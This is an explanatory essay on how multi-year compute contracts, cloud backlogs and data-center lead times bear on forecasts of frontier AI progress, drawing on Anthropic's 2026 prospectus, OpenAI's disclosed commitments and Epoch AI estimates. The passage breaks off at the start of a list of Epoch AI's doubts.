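# What multi-year compute contracts and backlogs reveal about frontier AI timelines

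## Compute contracts and the forecasting question

A compute contract is an agreement under which an AI developer pays another company for computing power, or "compute", to train, test and run its models. These contracts usually last several years and are often signed before the machines exist. The largest buyers are frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is also a frontier lab, but it relies mostly on its parent company's machines. The labs and their suppliers have signed for hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity, and some terms run for 20 years.

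Contracts of this size may be informative about the pace of AI progress, though they are hard to interpret. A lab that promises to pay for machines in 2030 must expect to have a use for them, and its staff know things about its research that outsiders do not. Forecasters have therefore begun to search contracts, loan terms and chip prices for hints. But a lab may sign for reasons that have little to do with better models. It may need machines for the customers it already has, or want to secure them before a rival does.

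### What a lab buys, and from whom

Anthropic's contracts are the easiest to inspect because in October 2026 the company published its prospectus (also called an S-1), which US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, along with SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips it owns. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) adds deals with Nscale and Lambda, which are neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

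In an ordinary cloud deal, the lab rents running machines, and the supplier owns the chips and maintains the building. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly and house them in data centers that partners run for it. Either way, it owns little. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

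One compute purchase can combine contracts of very different lengths. Anthropic's leases on equipment from the chip company Broadcom run for five years, while some of its agreements for power and buildings run for 20. It commits to buildings before chips, and it buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, an arrangement known as a minimum commitment, or take-or-pay.

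The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the largest cloud companies (known as hyperscalers), are also Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs."

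### Units

Companies announce deals in chips, in gigawatts or in dollars, and none of these converts exactly into the others.

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power, since a new chip may be several times as fast as an old one. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, which differ widely in speed. Analysts therefore use H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by how many H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, would match it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of the group's findings, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

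Data center builders prefer to measure capacity in gigawatts because the supply of electricity limits how many chips a site can run. In January 2026 the world's AI chips came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Outsiders use such ratios to estimate compute from power. For example, Epoch AI converted the total electric capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centers to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt that a lab contracts for 2029 should provide more compute than a gigawatt today.

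Operations, the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs, measure work done, whereas the other units measure capacity. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. A hundred thousand H100s running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10^26, and a real training run achieves only part of that.

The contracts are written in dollars, the hardest unit to convert into machines, since a sum may cover power, buildings and financing as well as chips. Reporters who read the same Anthropic prospectus arrived at totals from $542 billion to $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub explains that the figures in the prospectus overlap and cover different layers of spending.

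Even H100-equivalents are an incomplete measure of compute. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw arithmetic capacity of the chips had grown 2.6-fold.

### From a signature to a better model

A compute contract can speed up AI progress only if three steps succeed, and any of them can fail. The supplier has to turn the contract into running machines, the lab has to use some of those machines for research (experiments and training new models), and the research has to produce more capable AI.

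A compute contract does not guarantee working machines. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. But either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a passage in SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) highlighted. The firm commitment at any moment was therefore a little under $4 billion. Even if both sides want to keep a contract, late buildings or missing power connections can delay it.

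Even the machines that arrive may not be used for research, because labs can use the same chips to run finished models for paying customers, which is called inference. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Outside estimates rarely separate the two. Epoch AI counts research, training and inference together when it estimates the compute of five leading developers. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* leaves open whether to include the machines on which cloud companies serve a lab's models to their own customers. A cloud company's total order book is even weaker evidence of a lab's research compute, because it also covers other customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and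 Elon Musk's xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025.

Finally, research compute may yield more or less than the lab hoped. Researchers have proposed formulas that relate growth in compute to growth in capability, but the relationship is loose. Better methods can raise capability without new machines, and a lab can waste many machines on a run of bad ideas.

### What forecasters mean by timelines

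"AI timelines" are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability, and they depend heavily on the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put even odds on the full automation of labor 69 years later, in 2116, although the two questions are close in meaning. The review also separates the date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the later dates when people use it widely and it visibly changes the economy. Compute contracts bear most directly on the date a capability first exists.

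Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until it comes true or fails, so forecasters need something they can measure along the way, such as the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from the nonprofit testing group METR, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an even chance of completing software work that would take an expert 12 hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days, according to a METR estimate quoted in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, while doubling every 129 days multiplies it by about 50.

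The measure is rough, especially for the best models. METR (2026) puts the historical error at about a factor of two in either direction, and wider for recent models. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software tasks. METR is also running out of sufficiently hard tasks. According to Metavert, METR's page gave no horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as of October 2026. There is therefore too little data on the models needed to check whether last year's contracts predicted this year's horizons.

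The other measurable target is the automation of AI research, meaning the share of the work of building AI that AI systems do themselves. Sarma and colleagues regard it as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring later advances sooner. They suggest that forecasters with long timelines should revise them if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. One researcher at METR (2026) has published a model of when automation might become nearly complete. Evidence of automation is harder to get than time-horizon measurements, because most of it is inside the labs, and much of what becomes public is self-reported by people with a reason to overstate AI's contribution. More automated research work also does not guarantee more discoveries. Still, this target is directly tied to the contracts, because an AI system needs chips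 for all of its research, including the thinking a human could do without them.

### When a signal is informative

Call a world "fast" if AI capability keeps improving at its recent pace or quicker over the next few years, and "slow" if it falls well behind that pace. A piece of news helps a forecaster to tell the two apart if it passes three tests:

1. It arrives before the event it is supposed to predict.
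2. It is more likely in a fast world than in a slow one.
3. It adds to what the forecaster already knows.

Compute contracts are fairly timely indicators. If a lab signs 12 to 18 months before it can use the machines, outsiders could get that much warning, but they often get less. For example, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, but the public saw the figures only in late October.

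Telling a fast world from a slow one is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% belief in the fast world, and a cloud company then reports a record backlog, meaning more contracted but unearned revenue than ever before. Suppose too that a record had a 90% chance of appearing in a fast world and a 70% chance in a slow one. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

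A headline about an enormous sum has therefore raised the forecaster's belief by only six points, from 50% to about 56%. The size of the backlog matters only as far as it changes the ratio between the chance of a record in the fast world (90%) and in the slow one (70%). It would take nine independent signals of this strength to raise the belief from 50% to above 90%. The absence of a record would be much stronger evidence. It had a 10% chance in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow one, so it would cut the belief from 50% to 25%. If these numbers are roughly right, forecasters should watch for a slump in contracts more closely than for another record.

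The 90 and the 70 are illustrations, but there are good reasons to think records would also be common if AI progress were slow. Anthropic says it committed so early because "customer demand exceeds available compute," which describes demand for the models it already sells. Sarma and colleagues point out that firms may spend out of fear of falling behind a competitor, whatever they privately expect. Suppliers also help pay for the orders they receive. Forlini reports potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

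Suppose the cloud company reports another record three months later. This is weaker evidence than the first record, because most of the contracts in the new total were in the old one. If a second record, given the first, has a 98% chance in the fast world and a 96% chance in the slow one, the forecast rises only from 56% to 57%. It would rise to 62% if the second record were new evidence as strong as the first. The same deal can also appear twice, in the seller's backlog and in the buyer's commitments. Forecasters also already track data centers directly. Epoch AI follows the construction of large ones through satellite images and public permits, and has found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a contract that pays for the next step of that trend adds little new evidence.

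### How one review rates the signals

Sarma and colleagues rated six kinds of evidence that people often cite in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. One concerns scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a model's performance improves with more compute and data.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
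|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational, in either direction |
| Shift of forecasts toward earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters may be a biased group |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Assumes that current methods and benchmarks persist |
| Forecasts of a specific date | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a long way |
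| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No consensus, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

Sarma and colleagues caution that their ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts specific timelines, so the top two rows do not endorse compute contracts as a forecasting tool. In terms of the three tests, a series can rise steadily and rest on good data, yet be almost as likely if AI progress is slow as if it is fast. On their account, capital investment tracks the industry's belief in near-term progress, and that belief may be wrong.

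Its independence is also doubtful because, according to the same review, the firms making the largest investments often make the boldest predictions, so spending and forecasts reinforce each other. The ratings are also a matter of judgment. Language models drafted most of the review's text. Human researchers then checked and revised it, and they describe the result as less than a systematic review. No reviewer could have scored these signals against the arrival of AGI, because it has not happened. Tests today have to use measures that have already changed, such as delivered machines, rental prices and time horizons.

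## How to read a backlog

Cloud companies have some freedom over which promised payments to include in their backlogs, so two backlogs of the same size can represent very different amounts of compute. Some of the money may not be due until the 2040s, and some will never be due if the customer or the supplier backs out of the contract.

### RPO, backlog and purchase obligations

The strictest common measure of backlog is remaining performance obligations, or RPO. US accounting rules define it as the part of a contract's price that is for work the seller has not yet delivered. If a cloud company signs a five-year contract worth $10 billion a year and has delivered the first year, its RPO is $40 billion, even if the customer has already paid some of that in advance. The seller can count only promises that bind the customer. If either side can end a contract without penalty on 90 days' notice,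 only about 90 days of it belong in RPO, however long the two sides expect it to last.

Sellers also subtract money they do not expect to collect. According to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026), a guide for investors, the neocloud CoreWeave subtracts credits for poor service, revenue it may lose by delivering late, and reserved capacity that it has the right to resell. Even so, a contract can become less binding after the seller has counted it. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reclassified $1.9 billion of customers' advance payments because the contracts behind them had become cancellable.

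"Backlog", by contrast, includes whatever the company chooses to count. CoreWeave's backlog and RPO were nearly equal on September 30, 2026, at $132.5 billion and $132.3 billion. But most of the $20.3 billion backlog at IREN, another neocloud, consists of leases, which accounting rules exclude from RPO. A customer may get much the same machines whether it leases them or buys a cloud service that runs on them, but only the cloud service adds to the seller's RPO.

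Some companies publish backlogs long before they have much revenue. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter essay that compares such claims with company filings, cites SB Energy, a developer building data centers for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas. SB Energy reported a backlog of about $439 billion and 2025 revenue of $213.5 million. It describes the backlog as "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions." It expects to earn only about $1 billion of the total within 24 months, so anyone forecasting AI progress in 2027 or 2028 can ignore more than 99% of it.

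Purchase obligations are the buyer's side of the same promises, the minimum sums a company is bound to pay. Buyers separately report leases that have not yet started, so a lab's total is usually the sum of at least two figures. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments on June 30, 2026, in addition to the $321 billion of leases that had not begun.

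### The published totals

The largest sellers report the following.

| Company | What it counts | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | RPO, whole company | $664 billion | August 31, 2026 |
| Microsoft | RPO, business customers | $625 billion | December 31, 2025 |
| Amazon | Cloud backlog, contracts longer than one year | About $578 billion | September 30, 2026 |
| Google | Cloud backlog | About $240 billion | December 31, 2025 |
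| CoreWeave | RPO, whole company | $132.3 billion | September 30, 2026 |

These rows are not comparable. Microsoft's figure includes business software subscriptions as well as rented machines. Amazon's leaves out any contract with an original term of a year or less, so it omits the kind of short rentals labs sign when they run out of capacity. Google has changed its definition, so its older and newer totals are hard to compare with each other.

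The backlog figures also have different dates, which matters because the totals are growing so fast. Amazon's backlog was $244 billion at the end of 2025 and more than doubled in the next nine months, so the December figures for Microsoft and Google are probably far below their current ones. Since December, Anthropic alone has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, about half of Google's December backlog.

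### Counting the same dollar twice

The rows add up to more than $2.2 trillion, but that total overstates what customers have promised to spend on AI. It mixes software with chips and can count the same money more than once.

Suppose a lab agrees to pay a cloud company $100 million for computing power. The cloud company is short of machines, so it rents them from a neocloud for $70 million, and the neocloud rents the building and power from a developer for $30 million. The three sellers report backlogs of $100 million, $70 million and $30 million, which add up to $200 million, and the three buyers report purchase obligations with the same total. Yet only $100 million will enter the chain, and it pays for one set of machines. If the neocloud had dealt with the lab directly, the sellers' total would have been lower for the same compute. Combined backlogs can therefore rise just because more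 companies stand between the lab and the building.

Outsiders cannot easily correct backlog totals for compute that is counted twice. For example, Nscale, one of the neoclouds that supply Anthropic, had $103.4 billion of contracts at the end of August 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and only $2.6 billion of that was for capacity already in service. Anthropic accounts for up to $44.6 billion and Microsoft for up to $43.8 billion. But Microsoft also supplies Anthropic, which owes it at least $44.9 billion. If Microsoft uses some of Nscale's machines to serve Anthropic, the same compute appears in both Nscale's and Microsoft's backlogs. Neither company has published which machines will serve which customer, so outsiders cannot subtract the overlap.

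The financing can spread one deal across several companies' accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom, and four other companies each disclose parts of the arrangement. Other deals are missing from the filings. CoreWeave announced a multi-year contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but does not mention it in its filings with the US securities regulator. A forecaster who adds up filings can therefore count some machines twice and miss others.

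### How few buyers stand behind the totals

Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. If Oracle still counts all of that, the contract also makes up about 45% of Oracle's backlog. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon at about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog. At Nscale, Anthropic and Microsoft together account for about 85% of contract value.

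These backlogs are therefore not independent evidence. If Microsoft, Oracle and SB Energy all report records because OpenAI signed with each of them, a forecaster has learned about one company's plans, perhaps a part from each record. Applying the Bayesian arithmetic in the previous section would wrongly count each record as separate evidence.

US disclosure rules make the concentration hard to see. A company has to disclose when a customer supplies at least 10% of its revenue in a year, but need not name the customer. Cape Fear Advisors points out that no similar test applies to a customer's share of future orders, and companies report RPO as a single total. A customer could therefore account for half of a supplier's backlog without appearing in its accounts until the machines begin to run. SpaceX, for example, reported that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third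 quarter of 2026. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic.

Investors behave as if they know how few buyers there are. On October 8, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, while a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. The figures differed because investors had added an estimate of sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic counts in its revenue and OpenAI does not. CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%, though neither company had announced any change to its contracts.

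Commitments are much weaker at the end of the chain. Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, but as of June 2026 its own customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. For now, the money to pay suppliers has to come mostly from sales that customers haven't committed to. Kahn notes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has begun to offer discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

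### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic's prospectus is the most detailed public record of a frontier lab's obligations, though the figures changed as the company prepared to go public. The October 26, 2026 version left the grand total blank, which is one reason the totals in the press differed so widely. Forlini, for example, added $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic does not include that estimate in its own table of obligations. Her article dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, but by Global Data Center Hub's reading, Anthropic had only about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably signed most of the $417 billion later.

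A week later, in an amendment of November 2, Anthropic put its total purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion. It put them at $900.9 billion in another amendment on November 10. Of the later total, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, and its shares began trading two days later.

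The following table sets out its largest cloud contracts.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic must make up any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic must make up any shortfall; it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
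| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The first three amounts are minimums and the SpaceX amount is a maximum, but reports have added them together. Kahn, for example, gives "at least $389.9 billion" for the four suppliers, which matches the three minimums as of the October filing plus SpaceX's maximum.

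The duty to make up a shortfall is called a true-up. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services over the whole term, it would still owe the other $21.3 billion. This makes the Google and Amazon contracts about as firm as such promises get. They are less informative about timing, because a minimum for the whole term does not set how much Anthropic will use in any one year. Sean spreads each minimum evenly over its term and gets about $34 billion a year for the three clouds combined, but actual use may start low and climb steeply.

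The minimums have also been changing quickly, so a backlog can be out of date within days of publication. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on a draft of the prospectus, listed Google's minimum as $111 billion on October 21. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the figure was $114.5 billion in the public filing five days later and $121.3 billion a week after that.

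*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the contract's original and later terms. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, with a 90-day exit that opened after three months. By October, it had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side could give notice on the first agreement before January 2027, or on the second before March. Once both fixed periods are over, Anthropic will be committed to about three months' payments at any time, or $9 billion, which is less than a tenth of the headline sum.

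An exit clause of this kind does not show that the buyer doubts its own growth. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX also told the securities regulator that it could easily move the machines to other customers because AI compute was so scarce. The clause lets Anthropic stop paying, but it also lets SpaceX take its chips back, so Anthropic could lose a large supply of compute when it wanted more.

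Another part of the total depends on events that have not happened yet. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic put $213.8 billion, about 24% of its commitments, in arrangements that one side can end or that will start only if certain conditions are met. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a $34.9 billion part of the commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building, and that Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs. Anthropic expected to pay $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, so almost all of this uncertain spending would come after that date.

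Anthropic can comfortably afford the first year. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised $91.6 billion, before fees, from its share sale in November. Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that seven companies had also bought $26.0 billion of its shares privately. They included Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, all of which supply it with computing power or chips. The purchase is in addition to the supplier financing already mentioned and equals more than a third of what Anthropic owes over the 12 months to September 2027.

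### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has disclosed much less about its contracts. The public knows the headline sums of several deals, including the reported $300 billion with Oracle and a $250 billion commitment to Microsoft announced in October 2025, but not the payment schedules, the minimums or most of the exit terms. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of either sum OpenAI would owe if it stopped growing.

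In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the revision is not the cut of more than half that some readers took it for. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030 is $120 billion a year, a cut of about 30%. The actual cut may be smaller, because spending that grows quickly falls mostly in the later years, which the newer figure leaves out. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had signed binding contracts for all of the $1.4 trillion.

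Anthropic owes $451.6 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year, which is close to OpenAI's revised average. However, OpenAI's figure is a plan for all its spending, while Anthropic's covers only what it has already signed, so the similar averages do not show that the companies expect to buy similar amounts of compute.

### What the schedule implies about growth

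Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $39 billion a year. Its schedule of amounts due, listed by period below, can be compared with that rate.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
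| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

The middle row is $451.6 billion minus $70.7 billion, spread over three and a quarter years. On these numbers, Anthropic's spending grows 1.8-fold in the coming year. If it then rises smoothly and uses up the amount in the middle row, it grows by about 25% a year until 2030. After that, the annual average falls below what the company spends today.

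Frontier compute has been growing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year in the years to 2024. To match fourfold growth through spending alone, Anthropic would need to spend about $158 billion next year and roughly $10 trillion a year by the fourth year. No lab could commit to that much, so a fair comparison has to allow for compute getting cheaper. If each dollar buys 40% more compute every year, the contracts imply compute growth of about 2.5-fold next year and 1.75-fold in each year after that. The first figure is close to the 2.6-fold growth in the raw arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips over the year to November 2026, and both are well short of fourfold.

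The signed contracts are a poor forecast of total spending, mainly because Anthropic has not finished signing. Taken literally, they imply a slowdown, but with a lead time of 12 to 18 months, most of its contracts for 2029 and 2030 probably do not exist yet. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to about $105 billion, with terms of up to 20 years. Anyone who treated that schedule as a forecast would have expected spending to level off. Instead, Anthropic's compute bill rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and by November it owed two-thirds of that total in a single year.

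Obligations and expenses also measure different things, which makes the ratio of $70.7 billion to $39 billion less exact than it looks:

- The obligations are minimums. Anthropic can buy more from the same suppliers, and it often buys compute at short notice. Short-term contracts accounted for $5.0 billion of the third quarter's $9.86 billion.
- Short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts, according to Anthropic. As long-term capacity replaces it, each dollar should buy more computing power, so compute would grow faster than spending.
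- The schedule records payments when they fall due, while accountants record an expense as the company uses the machines. A payment made in advance enters the two figures at different times, and the cost of some leases reaches the accounts as depreciation and interest rather than as rent.
- The schedule probably counts the SpaceX contract only up to the earliest exit, as accounting practice would suggest. If both sides let it run until September 2027, Anthropic would owe a further $12 billion to $19 billion. Its spending would then be 2.1 to 2.3 times the current rate.
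- Anthropic leaves the $125 billion to $150 billion of extra Google chips out of the schedule. If it buys them in equal amounts each year from 2028 to 2031, the average for October 2027 to December 2030 rises from $117 billion to about $150 billion, and the growth rate from 25% to nearly 40% a year.

Most of these corrections raise expected growth, but the conditional contracts lower it. If Lambda, Nscale and others fail to raise money or find buildings, part of the $380.9 billion will never fall due. Suppliers may also deliver late, which would delay the payments too.

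Anthropic's planning gives another reason to treat the schedule as a floor. According to EconoTimes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If Anthropic still follows that rule, its contracts show roughly what it could afford in a bad case, but not how much it would buy in a typical one.

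Even this cautious schedule depends on a lot of growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, far less than the average of $117 billion a year in payments. In that quarter it spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support the payments, three times the current rate. But its revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026.

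The schedule may be nearly complete only for the next 12 months, because Anthropic has to sign for most of that capacity in advance. On that schedule, the company's compute spending will probably rise by at least 80% over the year, unless suppliers deliver late or agree to new terms. For later years, comparing successive filings is more useful. If the amount due by the end of 2030 is far above $451.6 billion in Anthropic's next annual report, the company is still signing new commitments faster than it is paying for existing ones. If the amount is close to what remains of the $451.6 billion after a year's payments, that would be the first sign in its contracts of a real slowdown.

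## From signed contract to running machines

A contract adds compute immediately only if the machines are already running when a lab signs it. Otherwise the supplier has to find a site, secure electricity, put up a building, obtain and install the chips, and hand over a system that the customer accepts. Lead time, the period from deciding to buy or build compute to being able to use it, limits how far ahead outsiders can learn about physical compute from a contract. A long lead time gives them more warning but also leaves more time for something to go wrong.

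### What happens after signing

Electricity is often the slowest part. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a buyer willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could have the power three to five years after deciding. The most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts had taken around five years to build. A data center can start sooner if it draws on an existing plant, but the plant's owners have probably promised much of its output to other customers. Amazon, for example, contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its campus in Pennsylvania. Two utilities then tried to hold Amazon to the 300 megawatts it was already buying, arguing that the deal let it avoid shared grid costs. According to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), power was still the bottleneck in November 2026.

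Constructing a building for a hundred thousand chips or more usually takes one to two years, but the range is wide. xAI finished its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days. In 2025, Meta expected its Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, four or five years later. Developers put up the largest sites one building at a time, so the compute from a one-gigawatt contract usually arrives in stages.

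An order for tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year to arrive if chipmakers have spare capacity. If they don't, they need about two years to upgrade a factory, because the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

Installation has become faster. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that about three months passed between hardware delivery and first income, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks." Across the industry, the gap between a chip's sale and its use is longer, partly because sellers may record a sale before the cloud company has the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

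Finally, the customer has to accept the machines. The neocloud IREN had aimed to be earning more than $4 billion a year from AI cloud services by the end of 2026, but it has moved that target to January 2027, or possibly the end of February, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN blamed suppliers' schedules and a design change by a customer it did not name. CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment. IREN described the revenue as contracted and funded, so neither a lack of demand nor a lack of money explains the delay. Its AI cloud revenue in the third quarter was $200 million, a fifth of the quarterly rate it is aiming for.

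Someone also has to pay for the buildout before the machines bring in revenue. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in advances from customers in the third quarter, more than its own operations brought in. So far, money seems to be a smaller obstacle than power for the leading labs. After studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint.

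### The forecast that lead times will slow growth

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how lead times change with the amount of compute a lab wants. Each dollar figure below is the scale of investment at which a step becomes necessary, not the price of that step.

| What the lab needs | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| To rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
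| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new, cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The estimates are rough. For a very large data center, for example, the table gives two to three years, while the accompanying essay gives one to three. Overall, though, lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment.

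Epoch AI argued that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute. Investors do not know how well a much larger system will pay, so they prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see the returns before funding the next stage. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Each stage takes longer to build than the last, so investors wait longer to see returns and decide on the next one.

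Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. After adjusting for lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035.

The slip reaches five years because the delays accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, each adding a year to the lead time, so the extra lead time rises from zero to 1.8 years, an average of 0.9. On the old trend, the climb takes 5.3 years. In a simple model where each year's worth of growth takes an average of 0.9 years longer, the climb takes 5.3 × 1.9, or about 10 years, and ends close to the published date.

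The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether each stage has to wait for the previous one. If a lab orders its next machines before seeing what the current ones earn, the delays overlap, and the trillion-dollar date slips by about two years instead of five. Labs already do this to some extent. Anthropic expects to buy Google chips for 2028 to 2031, although it does not yet have all the capacity it ordered for 2026.

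Epoch AI expressed several doubts of its own:

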